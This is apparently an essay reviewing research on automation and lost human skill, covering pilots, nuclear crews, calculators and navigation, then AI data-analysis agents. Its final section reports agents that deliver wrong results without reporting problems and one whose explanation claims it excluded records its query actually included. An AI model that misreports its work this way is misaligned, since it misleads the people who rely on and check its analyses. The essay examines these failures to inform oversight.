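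The trade-off was much steeper in experiments that compared a machine that only analyses information with one that also chooses what to do. In these experiments, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers think that people who still choose the actions understand the situation better. That fits the earlier finding that people recover better if they have been doing some of the work. But the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two experiments in this group measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both.

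These experiments, including Endsley and Kiris's, were also too short to show whether skills fade. People who had handed over more of a task were less ready to take it back, probably because they had lost track of what was going on.

### Do professionals show the same pattern?

Most of the people in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else: two used military personnel, one air traffic controllers and one airline pilots. Of the four, only the experiment with controllers measured how people performed by hand after a breakdown, and the degree of automation made no difference. The pilots performed worse when their automation failed, but the meta-analysis did not count this as taking over after a breakdown. So there was very little evidence about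 professionals in either direction.

Jamieson and Skraaning (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020) then tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out written procedures with four degrees of computer automation, from none to a great deal. While a crew was testing the system that relieves excess pressure, a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the plant from losing coolant. The stuck valve caused trouble again later, when the crew also had to deal with a disturbance elsewhere and an automatic shutdown of the reactor.

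More automation made no measurable difference to how well the crews handled the fault, or to their workload. Their situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The valve had failed, but the computer that helped with the procedures had not, and more help from a working computer could easily make people better at dealing with a broken valve. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve also prevented the computer from going on to the next step. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule*, similarly argue that operators regard any fault that deprives them of the automation's support as an automation failure. Operators may well see it that way, but a computer that stops at a broken valve is much easier to deal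 with than one that recommends the wrong step, and nobody tested the crews on a wrong recommendation.

The measure of situation awareness was also unusual. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, which is a good reason to doubt that awareness improved. But the meta-analysis has a similar weakness, because it sometimes used people's errors as evidence that they had lost awareness.

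Wickens and colleagues add that an experiment with eight crews might miss a real effect, that it did not measure how the crews performed in normal conditions, and that the operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect, and again found no effect on response time or performance. They think the operators' complaints may reflect unfamiliarity with the new system.

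Wickens and colleagues rightly say that the question remains open for real workplaces. But the dispute has limited bearing on the lost-practice argument. Each crew worked with all four degrees of automation in the same experiment, so its skills were the same throughout. The result suggests that experienced crews can move between degrees without much trouble. Neither the experiment nor the meta-analysis shows how a crew would cope after ten years with the highest degree.

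### Machines that almost never fail

Fewer experiments have varied reliability itself. In one from 1993, May and colleagues found that people detected more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. The complacency experiments had a similar result, since people missed more failures when the machine's performance never varied. But in a test of simulated air traffic control from the late 1980s, people with a computer aid showed no sign of being less alert, or worse at detecting the conflicts between aircraft that the aid missed.

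In most such experiments, the machine fails several times within an hour or so, while a good machine at work might fail once in several months. People are often bad at detecting the first failure and better at detecting later ones, once they know the machine can go wrong. Experiments with frequent failures may therefore make supervisors look more capable than they would be with a machine that has never failed before.

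Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, tested conditions closer to real ones. They asked 73 people to supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made only two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of the people caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. The difference is unsurprising, since a false alarm attracts attention and a miss doesn't. People who didn't notice the mistakes, and so took them for successes, trusted the automation more afterwards.

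This experiment shows that most people can overlook a rare omission. It does not show that rarity was the cause, because Sibley and colleagues do not report a comparison with a less reliable machine, which might have produced the same result. The time people have spent on the task may also matter. In a flight simulation in which the automation failed just once, more people noticed the failure when it happened in the first 10 minutes of a half-hour session than in the last 10. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, concluded that complex work and long experience with a highly reliable system may severely impair people's ability to notice something unexpected.

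People may be right to check a machine less often when it is more reliable. If the machine fails a tenth as often, an hour of checking will uncover about a tenth as many failures, and the person may have better uses for that hour. Whether checking less does harm overall depends on both how rare failures have become and what share of them people miss.

### How much harm does the lost skill do?

As a made-up example, suppose a person doing a job by hand makes a harmful mistake 1 time in 100, and a machine doing the same job fails 1 time in 1,000. A supervisor who has stayed in practice notices and fixes 90% of the machine's failures before they do harm, while one who is out of practice does this for 30%.

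If the machine fails at rate *f* and the supervisor catches a share *r* of the failures, the rate of uncaught failures is *f*(1 − *r*). This is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, with the practised supervisor and 0.001 × 0.7, or 7 in 10,000, with the unpractised one.

| How the job is done | Harmful failures per 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|
| By hand | 100 |
| By machine, with an unpractised supervisor | 7 |
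| By machine, with a practised supervisor | 1 |

Conditional harm is the expected harm once the machine has failed. It is seven times higher with the unpractised supervisor, who lets 70% of failures through instead of 10%. Total harm also depends on how often the machine fails, and because failures are rare, it is still about 14 times lower than when people did the job by hand. An investigator who studies only the failures will therefore see supervisors who have become much worse at their work, even though the annual figures show a large improvement.

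The manager could do better still by preserving the skill, since losing it adds six failures per 10,000 jobs. Those extra failures hardly matter if they are misprints in a newsletter, but they matter a great deal if they are overdoses. When failures are that serious, as at the chemical plant, handing the skill to the machine is unsafe even though the machine is worth having.

A more reliable machine can also lead to more uncaught failures overall. Suppose the practised supervisor's company replaces its machine with one that is five times as reliable, failing 1 time in 5,000. The supervisor now has so little to do that they get out of practice and catch only 30% of its failures. The rate of uncaught failures rises from 1 to 1.4 in 10,000. If the supervisor still caught 30%, a machine that failed 1 time in 7,000 would bring the rate back to 1 in 10,000, and a more reliable one would lower it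 further.

There is a limit to how much harm this kind of decline can do. The practised supervisor misses one failure in ten, so a supervisor who loses all skill can miss at most ten times as large a share. If the new machine is more than ten times as reliable as the old one, and each failure does the same damage as before, missed failures will do less damage in total however much skill the supervisor loses. The limit is higher for a supervisor who was better to begin with, since one who used to catch 99% of failures could become a hundred times worse.

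Skill is only part of *r*, because a supervisor has to notice a failure before they can fix it. If the unpractised supervisor notices 40% of failures and can fix three-quarters of those, *r* is 30%, as in the example. Perfect training in fixing failures would raise *r* only to 40%, because the supervisor would still miss the rest. If people miss most failures because they aren't looking, as may have happened in the search-feed experiment, practice at doing the job by hand may not help much.

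Nobody has measured *r* in the same people before and after years of working with a machine, so the sevenfold difference is only an illustration. The real difference could be much smaller, particularly for people who learned the job thoroughly and still do some of it.

### Failures that cost more

So far, every failure in the model has done the same amount of damage. But a machine's failures may do more damage than a person's mistakes, for instance when an automatic controller hides a fault until the fault is out of control. Suppose each uncaught machine failure does 20 times as much damage as a mistake made by hand. Whether the company should have the machine then depends on the supervisor's skill. With an unpractised supervisor, the machine does 40% more damage in total than people did by hand, but with a practised one it does 80% less.

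The failures that remain may also be the hardest ones, because engineers deal first with the faults they can foresee and leave the rest to the operator. Whether this makes practice more important depends on whether a practised person could solve the hard cases. Suppose the practised supervisor catches only 35% of them and the unpractised one still catches 30%. Losing the skill then adds only half an uncaught failure per 10,000 jobs, and the company would do better to spend its money on a machine that shuts down safely than on keeping its supervisors in practice. This is the difficulty with P2 again, since routine practice helps only with failures that resemble routine work.

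A few experts can support many users only if the users don't all need help at once, and a single flaw can affect many users at once. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use the same software, that it fails at each of them on one day in 1,000, and that a team of experts can help up to ten hospitals a day. If the failures are unrelated, about one hospital a day needs help, and the team can almost always provide it. If the failures all have the same cause, no hospital needs help for years, and then all 1,000 need it on the same day. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the team can help only 1% of the hospitals.

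The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a shared flaw can cause repeated accidents. Its flight-control software could push the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. This contributed to two crashes, less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Van Paassen and colleagues emphasise that the designers had built the system from layers of separate rules. Every 737 MAX had the same flaw, so the second crew faced much the same problem as the first. But a single redesign can remove a shared flaw everywhere, whereas people's bad habits have to be corrected one person at a time.

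A backup is also less useful if it tends to fail along with the main machine. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulated air traffic control experiment in which people could have a simpler aid alongside a more automated one. It concludes that the simpler aid can help if it stays reliable when the more automated one fails, but can do harm if it fails too.

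### Why has flying become safer?

Flying has become much safer as automation has spread, as Strauch's accident figures for the United States showed. One might expect it to have become more dangerous if automation erodes pilots' skills. The deadliest US airline accident since those figures appeared in 2017 did not involve pilots failing to take over from an autopilot. It was a collision near Washington in January 2025 between a regional jet and an army helicopter, which killed 67 people.

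This is a serious objection to the view that the loss of skill outweighs the benefits of automation. Total harm has fallen despite whatever skill airline pilots have lost. But the improvement doesn't show that pilots are as good as they used to be at handling failures. In the model, total harm fell by 93% when a machine with an unpractised supervisor replaced manual work, even though that supervisor was seven times more likely than a practised one to let a failure through.

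Pilots still have trouble with automation. Between 1972 and 2013, major airlines had at least 26 accidents in which automation was involved and the pilots struggled to understand what was happening. That is about two every three years, while the number of flights grew greatly.

The BEA's investigation of Air France 447 gives a rough idea of *r* for one kind of failure. Of the 18 crews in that flight and the 17 similar incidents the BEA examined, 17 survived the loss of their airspeed readings, or about 94%. The BEA did not choose these incidents at random, so the true share could be higher or lower. Many of these crews survived without much skill in that emergency, perhaps because an airliner in cruise will usually keep flying safely if the pilots do very little. After the accident, European regulators made airlines replace the most vulnerable type of speed probe, which reduced *f* without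 making any pilot more skilful.

Flying also became safer for reasons other than automation. Engines became more reliable, crews learned to work together better, and investigators used each accident to prevent others. Some of the most valuable new equipment warns pilots that they are about to hit the ground or another aircraft. It has a low degree of automation, and pilots lose no flying practice by having it. If these warnings account for much of the improvement, we can learn less from the safety record about what happens when people hand over a skill.

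Airline pilots also have to return to the simulator regularly, so the record comes from an industry that automated a job and also paid to keep people trained for some of the automation's failures. That record counts against P5 more than against P3. An industry that bought the automation without the training could not count on the same result.

To find out whether pilots have become worse at taking over, airlines and regulators would have to count how often the automation failed or handed back control in each decade, and how many of those flights ended badly. They would also have to compare similar failures, because a modern autopilot may disconnect only in conditions that would have been hard for any pilot in 1983.

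## When can a skill be lost without harm?

The lost-practice argument needs all five of its premises. If one is false for a particular job, people can forget how to do that job without making the machine's failures more harmful. P3 and P4 are mostly about how people learn and forget, which an employer can't do much about. P1, P2 and P5 depend more on the job and on how engineers design the machine, so they can be true for a chemical plant and false for a pocket calculator.

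### When nobody has to take over

Lifts once had attendants, who moved the car with a lever and needed practice to stop it level with the floor. Hardly anyone can do this now, and passengers are no worse off. If a modern lift's controls fail, the brakes hold the car, and the passengers press a button and wait for an engineer. The engineer needs skill at repairing lifts, not at driving them. P1 is false here because nobody has to take over the driving.

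Bainbridge thought that any process that is simple and cheap to shut down should shut down automatically. For other processes, she thought the right response depended on the time available. If operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, the equipment must respond automatically, whatever that costs. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of a failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. For failures that are fast but leave slightly more time, an operator might delay the effects with a response practised so often that it takes no thought.

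But automatic shutdown makes P1 false only for failures that the machine can detect, and only where people can wait without much harm. Payroll software that crashes two days before payday has stopped safely, but several hundred people may go unpaid unless somebody in the office can still work out wages by hand. Software that deducts too much tax from everyone without detecting the error doesn't stop at all.

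### When a cheaper skill will do

P2 is false if people can deal with a machine's failures in some way that is easier than using the skill they gave up. The adult who can no longer divide 7,254 by 31 on paper can still round the numbers to 7,200 and 30 and see that the answer must be near 240. The calculator shows 234, which looks right. If they had pressed the multiplication key by mistake, it would have shown 224,874, and if they had left out the 2, about 24. Rounding won't reveal that they typed 7,245, which gives 233.7, but repeating the calculation probably will.

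Estimation is enough here because the mistake is also easy to fix. A plant operator who sees that a tank is about to overflow has noticed a failure just as easily, but must then steady the process, which still takes the old skill. P2 is false only if people can easily fix a failure as well as notice it.

Calculator users also need to know which calculation to do. Retyping doesn't help someone who divides when they should have multiplied. The usual view that calculators are harmless therefore depends on the assumption that people can still set up a problem and estimate the answer.

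### What calculators did to arithmetic

According to Brookings (2016), more than 120 studies have compared pupils who used calculators with pupils who followed the same mathematics curriculum without them. Hembree and Dessart's 1986 meta-analysis combined 79 calculator studies, and Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis combined 54.

*Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) compares two meta-analyses of calculator use in lessons. On calculation tests taken without calculators, pupils who had used calculators in lessons scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than other pupils in the earlier meta-analysis and 0.02 lower in the later one. On tests that allowed calculators, they scored 0.64 and 0.32 higher. They were also slightly better at solving problems, by about 0.2 in both meta-analyses. Brookings counts a third meta-analysis in favour of calculators,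 but Hodgen and colleagues left it out because it covers mostly the same studies as Ellington's.

This is good evidence that pupils can use calculators and still learn arithmetic. It doesn't show that schools could stop teaching arithmetic, because the pupils with calculators followed the same curriculum as everyone else. Most of the studies in Ellington's meta-analysis tested pupils as soon as the teaching ended, and too few tested them again later to show how much they retained. No study in either meta-analysis is more recent than 2002, when few pupils carried a phone with a calculator.

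These studies don't explain why an adult can safely forget long division. Whether it is safe depends on the adult being able to estimate and having a spare calculator.

### Do people notice a wrong answer?

People who can estimate don't always do so. In the first experiment in *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave 240 students six problems and an on-screen calculator. For half of the students, the calculator added 15% to the answers to two of the problems. In one, students had to work out how old a woman born in 1942 was in 1994, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. Only 21% of those who used the calculator for this problem re-entered the calculation or gave the right answer anyway. On a harder problem involving division, 7% did.

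An error of 15% is easy to miss, so LaCour and colleagues increased it to 120% in a second experiment. Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* reports that 47% of students still showed no suspicion when the calculator gave the age of a woman of about 50 as 114. In a third experiment, the researchers offered a reward for good performance. Students got more problems right overall, but they were no more suspicious of the calculator.

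The Conversation's *Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you?* defends the students on the grounds that their mistakes had no real consequences and that people can't spend their time deciding whether to trust every tool. This is fair, since real calculators don't add 15% to their answers, but people make mistakes with them too. In the first experiment, 13% of the students whose calculator worked properly got the division problem wrong. Someone who accepts an absurd answer from a rigged calculator would probably also accept one caused by pressing the wrong key.

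More numerate students were more likely to become suspicious. This may be because they were more careful, or because suspicion depends on a feel for numbers. The numeracy tests covered topics such as fractions, probability and estimation, so the result gives no particular reason to practise long division.

People can safely leave long division to the calculator for most purposes. Practising it would help them catch more mistakes only if they redid the sum on paper, which few people with a calculator would bother to do, and most of the mistakes they missed would do little harm. The stakes are higher for a nurse working out a dose, because a misplaced decimal point can mean ten times too much of a drug. But the nurse needs to know what a normal dose looks like, and perhaps to have a colleague check the calculation, much more than they need long division.

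### Calculators for young children

The effect of calculators on children who are still learning arithmetic is more disputed. Hembree and Dessart found that fourth-grade pupils, who are nine or ten, did 0.15 standard deviations worse at calculation if they had used calculators. This result comes from only seven studies, and Ellington's later meta-analysis can't settle the matter. Brookings points out that fewer than 20% of its studies included pupils in the fourth grade or below, when children learn basic arithmetic. The reassuring averages therefore come mostly from older pupils.

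Other evidence suggests that age matters. In an international comparison from 2007, countries that let nine- and ten-year-olds use calculators freely had lower scores at that age than countries that restricted or banned calculators. Among 13- and 14-year-olds, countries with unrestricted use scored higher than those with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about calculators. An English study of primary schools found lower attainment both where pupils had calculators on most days and where they rarely had them.

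The best case for giving young children calculators comes from an English project called Calculator-Aware Number. The children had calculators throughout primary school, but their teachers also taught them to break numbers into parts and work with them in their heads. Ruthven found in 1998 that these children understood arithmetic better and were more fluent at it than children from other schools. They also used calculators less. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the calculators from that of the mental arithmetic, but it suggests that children can grow up with calculators and still learn to estimate if somebody teaches them.

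Estimation depends on some arithmetic. To estimate 7,254 divided by 31 as 240, a person has to know that 30 times 240 is 7,200. An adult who learned this as a child can forget long division and still estimate. A child who uses a calculator for everything may never learn to estimate, and then has no easy way to catch mistakes made in using it. Relying on a calculator can therefore be safe for the adult but unsafe for the child.

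### Navigating by the stars

Before satellite navigation, sailors on the open sea calculated their position from the exact time and the angle between a star and the horizon, which they measured with a sextant. Most people who sail today can safely forget how to do this. Close to shore, a sailor whose satellite receiver breaks can steer by landmarks and the depth of the water, so P2 is false. On a longer voyage, a spare receiver can replace the broken one. But a spare doesn't help if somebody jams the satellite signals, because both receivers need them.

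A navy has to plan for an enemy who does that. The US Naval Academy nevertheless ended its courses in celestial navigation in 1998, according to Laursen's (2015) *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant*. A military exercise had exposed serious weaknesses to cyberattack the year before, as described in Lawfare's *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats*, which argues that crews should keep manual methods. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reports that the Navy stopped all such training in the fleet in 2006, then resumed it for ships' navigators in 2011.

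The Naval Academy began teaching celestial navigation again in 2015. One of its instructors told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that the Navy had given it up because computers were so good, but that "there's no backup". The Navy was responding to the threat of cyberattack, not an accident. By then, few of its future officers had any experience of celestial navigation. When an instructor asked a class of 20 midshipmen who had ever found their position by the stars, one raised her hand and another wavered, according to KPBS's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016).

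The new teaching was a three-hour part of a much broader navigation course and left out the core of a celestial navigator's work, according to the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator. The U.S. Navy says nearly 600 midshipmen a year also learned something about celestial navigation on summer cruises. But the cruises gave them an understanding of its benefits and of what a day's navigation involves, which is less than being able to do it. People also forget this kind of skill quickly because it involves many separate steps and much mental work. After three hours in a classroom, most officers would probably be unable to find their position a few years later.

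A ship in the middle of an ocean usually has hours to find its position, so one practised navigator on board can do it for everyone. The Navy was probably wrong to let the whole fleet lose the skill, but most officers can safely lose it as long as every ship carries someone who still practises.

Specialists also make it easier to bring a skill back. The US Coast Guard Academy dropped celestial navigation in 2005 and restored it after 2008, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. An organisation can do this while it still has people who can teach the subject. It would be impossible in the first week of a war, and harder after forty years, when the last of those people had retired.

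### Bainbridge's remedies

If people do have to take over and need the old skill, P5 is the remaining premise to dispute. Bainbridge first suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable, and told them to provide a simulator instead.

The simulator need not always be expensive. Bainbridge thought a very primitive one could teach operators the basic behaviour of the process. Operators can learn to recognise some faults from pictures of the control panel, if the fault is visible once the readings have settled and there is time to wait until then. To learn to recognise a fault from how the readings change over time, they need a simulator whose readings change too. They need a realistic copy of the controls only when they have to learn to react quickly and accurately.

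Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. A trainer can choose a rare fault that the trainees have never met and have them work out what is wrong from what they already know about the plant. The next real fault will be different, but they will have practised reasoning about an unfamiliar one.

Other remedies reduce the need for skill. Bainbridge recommended alarms for any rare event that operators must notice quickly, with backup alarms in case the first ones fail. The automatic system should also monitor the readings for unusual movements, because it may mask a fault by correcting for it. She favoured wiring the most important displays directly to the plant so that they would still work if the computer failed. She also wanted machines to fail obviously. Where a person must check the details of a machine's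 decisions, she wanted the machine to use methods the person can follow.

### Does manual practice work?

Aviation regulators now recommend something close to Bainbridge's first suggestion. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, reports that in 2013 the European regulator advised airlines to include manual flying in every pilot's regular retraining and to encourage it on ordinary flights where feasible. In 2017 the US regulator recommended that airlines let pilots switch off the autopilot as often as they safely could. But Leonidov notes that neither regulator specifically requires manual practice more often than the annual checks, which usually include only a little manual flying as part of a larger exercise.

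There is some evidence that the practice helps. In the study of 126 airline pilots, those who had recently flown by hand flew more precisely. But pilots may be practising the wrong skills. In the 2014 simulator experiment, 11 of the 16 Boeing 747 pilots said they at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep up their skills, but most kept the flight director's guidance, and none practised navigating without the computer. They mostly practised the hand-eye skills that last longest and neglected the cognitive skills that seem to fade most. Even if an airline faithfully followed advice about manual flying, its pilots could still neglect those cognitive skills.

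Accident figures don't yet show whether the advice has worked. Leonidov counted 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which crews lost control of an airliner in flight, and found that reports on 41 of them mentioned poor manual flying, slow recognition of what the aircraft was doing or wrong control inputs. A well-practised pilot can still be slow to recognise a problem, so the figure doesn't measure lost skill. It also doesn't compare airlines that encourage manual flying with airlines that don't. Leonidov proposes a training programme with more manual flying, but nobody has tested it yet.

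Manual practice also leads to more mistakes when the machine is better at the job, as it usually is. Suppose the automatic controller makes one mistake an hour, operators make ten, and the operators take over for one hour of an eight-hour shift. The shift will then have 17 mistakes, more than double the eight the controller would have made alone. Managers can limit the damage by scheduling practice for a quiet hour, when mistakes are easy to correct, but operators will learn less than they would in a busy one.

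### Do drills and simulators work?

People can practise on a simulator without their mistakes doing any damage. Boet and colleagues reported in 2011 that anaesthetists retained their skill in a complex procedure for at least a year after a single session on a realistic simulator. Preparing for a rare emergency would then take little training. Simple refreshers often failed with soldiers, though, so whether a drill works evidently depends on the skill, the quality of the drill and how well people first learned the skill.

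Drills are less helpful if the emergency is unfamiliar. The 747 pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when their instruments failed. But only seven of the 16 said they had such practice at least sometimes, so the study could have detected only a very large benefit. The study also relied on the pilots' own accounts of their training, and "sometimes" may have meant one exercise several years earlier. Still, the result suggests that a session on instrument failures may not prepare pilots for a failure they haven't practised. The copilots of Air France 447 had practised losing their airspeed readings just after take-off, but the readings failed at 35,000 feet.

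Neither case counts against Bainbridge's recommendation, because she wanted trainers to teach general strategies and these pilots had probably rehearsed a few familiar failures. But there is little direct evidence for her recommendation either. Leonidov writes that training with realistic automation failures has been effective in maintaining manual skills, and cites three works. One of them is Bainbridge's 1983 paper, which recommends simulator training but doesn't test whether it maintains skills.

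P5 therefore looks false for emergencies that people can foresee and rehearse, at least in industries that can afford good simulators. It is much harder to dismiss for unforeseen failures.

### Do backups and clearer machines work?

A second machine can remove the need for a skilled person if it doesn't share the first machine's flaws and somebody pays attention to it. Some of the 747 pilots had a spare altimeter but never looked at it, so it didn't help them. Engineers can solve this by having a computer compare the instruments and, unlike the computers on Air France 447, report any disagreement.

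Machines whose failures are easy to notice have a better record. In Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear simulator, the computer stopped at the stuck valve, which probably helped the crews see where the trouble was. The failure was harder to recognize on the Boeing 737 MAX, where software that the pilots didn't know about pushed the nose down. Hollnagel and Dekker write that Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training. The software was there partly to make the new aircraft handle like the old ones, so the similarity that seemed to make training unnecessary depended on the software that pilots most needed to know about.

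### The case against relying on training and procedures

Hollnagel and Dekker object more broadly to remedies of this kind. They revive Taylor and Garvey's 1959 comparison with Procrustes, a robber in Greek legend who made his guests fit an iron bed by stretching the short ones and cutting the legs of the tall ones. Training can stretch people by giving them abilities nobody has naturally, such as flying an airliner, but it can also cut them down by teaching them to do exactly what the job description requires. Hollnagel and Dekker think human factors specialists have too often treated the variety in how people work as a fault to eliminate.

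Hollnagel and Dekker make a similar point about written procedures. People who write procedures have to imagine the work, and the real work always differs somewhat. They describe anaesthetic teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to connect, label, zero and rearrange the channels on the display before every operation. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, despite all this work. The equipment was useful only because the staff adapted it in a way its designers hadn't planned.

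If people have to adapt even on ordinary days, they will have to adapt much more when a machine fails in an unexpected way. An employer who drills them in a fixed procedure may train away some of the flexibility they need. Hollnagel and Dekker add that breaking the rules can be safer than following them, particularly in unusual situations. They cite several works for this but don't say how often it is true. Experience with lost airspeed readings doesn't settle the matter, because the crews who survived rarely used the correct procedure, and neither did the copilots of Air France 447, which crashed.

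The criticism is therefore strongest against employers who think that a manual and an annual drill have replaced the practice people used to get. It is weaker against training itself, since by Hollnagel and Dekker's own account the 737 MAX pilots had too little of it. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to Bainbridge's general strategies, because they give operators more ways to respond. Hollnagel and Dekker advise asking the people who do the work what gets in their way before designing the next machine. They don't show that this prevents accidents, but it takes little effort, and the designers of the heart monitor might have learned from it what their display was missing.

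## How does checking an AI-generated analysis differ from supervising a plant?

Suppose a scientist wants to know whether free bus passes for jobseekers reduce unemployment. Half of a country's 1,000 counties offer the passes. The scientist gives the analysis to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a task in many steps. The agent collects the data, compares the counties and adjusts for average income. But 200 counties have no income records, and the software leaves out any county with a missing value. The agent doesn't mention this. The code runs without an error, and according to the finished table, the passes cut unemployment by 2 percentage points.

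The 200 counties are mostly rural and have few buses, so the passes make no difference there. The average effect across all 1,000 counties is therefore 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 points. The error looks small, but a minister who reads the table may pay for passes in every rural county, where they will have no effect.

A scientist who used to do analyses now checks the ones an AI agent produces, much as a plant operator who used to control the process now monitors the automatic controller. The lost-practice argument applies to the scientist only if its five premises also hold for checking analyses.

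### Failures without an alarm

According to P1, the machine sometimes fails and a person must deal with the failure. Agents do fail. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran an existing data-analysis agent on 1,054 test tasks and examined the 580 runs that scored zero. In 405 of them, the agent delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting any problem. They also describe an agent that lost a year of data when it joined two tables, which is very close to losing the counties. Another was supposed to put two top-five rankings side by side, but it paired every entry in one with every entry in the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows.

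These runs all used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on tasks that researchers had chosen as a test, so a scientist with a stronger model might see far fewer errors. But silent errors have also occurred elsewhere. *DAComp* (2025) describes an agent that overlooked two data sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, which spoiled all its later work. *BIABench* (2026) describes an agent that counted 1,609 cell nuclei in 27 sets of microscope images, made a quality-control picture for each set and announced that it had finished, but the result was wrong even though the analysis looked sound.

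A failing plant usually gives some sign, such as a rising temperature, unless the controller is masking the fault. An analysis gives no such sign when an agent drops 200 counties from the data. The agent's explanation may not reveal the error either. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can say it excluded trial accounts when the query it ran included them. Reading the explanation is therefore not enough to check the analysis.

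Programmers can build some alarms easily. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), an agent had to average measurements of the Earth's magnetic activity from three files. The software mistook the first row of data for column names, and merging the files produced a table 260 times too long. No error message appeared, but a simple rule that flags any table growing more than fivefold caught the problem. A rule that compares the number of counties before and after each step would catch the 200 missing counties.

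Such rules catch only errors somebody has thought of. Yan and colleagues built a system that checks many of an agent's steps against the data, and silent errors fell from 405 to 289. Errors in transforming the data fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered analyses, but errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This makes sense, because whether a study needs the rural counties depends on what the scientist wants to know, which can't be determined by counting rows.

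### Time to think

A scientist who suspects an analysis is wrong is much better off than a plant operator who suspects a fault. The scientist can put the table aside for a month, run the code again or ask a colleague, and the delay won't make a tank overflow. They don't need an equivalent of the operator's skill at making adjustments of the right size at the right time. They also don't need to keep track of a changing process, because the data stay the same.

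Bainbridge wrote in her conclusion that people working without time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers". Her evidence was the ingenuity of the suggestions she had just reviewed for getting people and computers to work together, so she had researchers in mind. Her concession therefore fits scientists better than people in a control room. But those researchers were working in their own field and knew they had a problem to solve. The scientist with the county table has plenty of time but no reason to suspect a problem.

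Scientists can also correct an error after publication, though this can take years. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands*, recount the case of A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California. In 2023, its researchers reported that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. Robert Palgrave, a chemist in London, and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the results that same year and concluded that none of the compounds was new. *Nature* published a correction in 2026. The minister may likewise have bought the bus passes before a journal corrects the county study.

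Time pressure can also return if the agent produces too much. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, estimates that a person needs two to three weeks to read and synthesise 100 to 200 papers, and describes an AI system that produces a synthesis in under ten minutes. If a careful check of a county study takes a day, a scientist can easily check one a week but would have to leave at least half unchecked if ten arrived.

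An operator can't slow the plant to a comfortable speed, whereas a scientist can ask the agent for fewer studies. Rivals may not do the same, but institutions can set a limit for everyone, and some have started to. The US National Institutes of Health now accepts only six grant proposals a year from each lead researcher, according to *The uncritical adoption of AI in science is alarming*, a May 2026 comment in Nature.

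### Must a person be able to do an analysis to judge it?

According to P2, dealing with a failure takes skills that the routine work exercised. Zhang, a sociologist, puts this very strongly: "Verification requires the same expertise as production." A researcher who has never sorted interview transcripts into themes can't tell whether an AI has found the right ones. Zhang says the same of difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time in places that have a policy and places that don't. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the policy. Students can see when an AI tests this assumption wrongly if they have worked through a difficult case by hand, but not if they only know which command to run.

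The Nature comment offers a reason why this might be so. Much of what scientists know is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words. It includes a sense of what reasonable data look like and whether a result fits with earlier work. Scientists learn this through apprenticeship and entry-level tasks, and AI is now taking over those tasks. Someone who has spent a summer cleaning county data knows, perhaps from having lost some counties by mistake, that small rural counties often have gaps, so they check the number of counties before looking at the estimate.

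Redoing an analysis by hand can reveal what an AI agent missed. In *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science*, Graham Straus and Andy Hall (2026) describe how Hall, a Stanford professor, had Anthropic's agent Claude Code extend a study of voting by mail that used county data from California, Utah and Washington. The agent reproduced the original estimates exactly and extended the main results in less than an hour. Straus, a PhD candidate, then rebuilt the new data by hand and found that the agent had left out the races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington in 2020 and 2024.

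This omission did little damage. The main estimate, the effect of voting by mail on the Democrats' share of the vote, was 0.3 percentage points in the agent's version and 0.4 in Straus's. Every county in Utah and Washington already voted by mail, so the missing races would have added no new comparison between counties with and without the policy.

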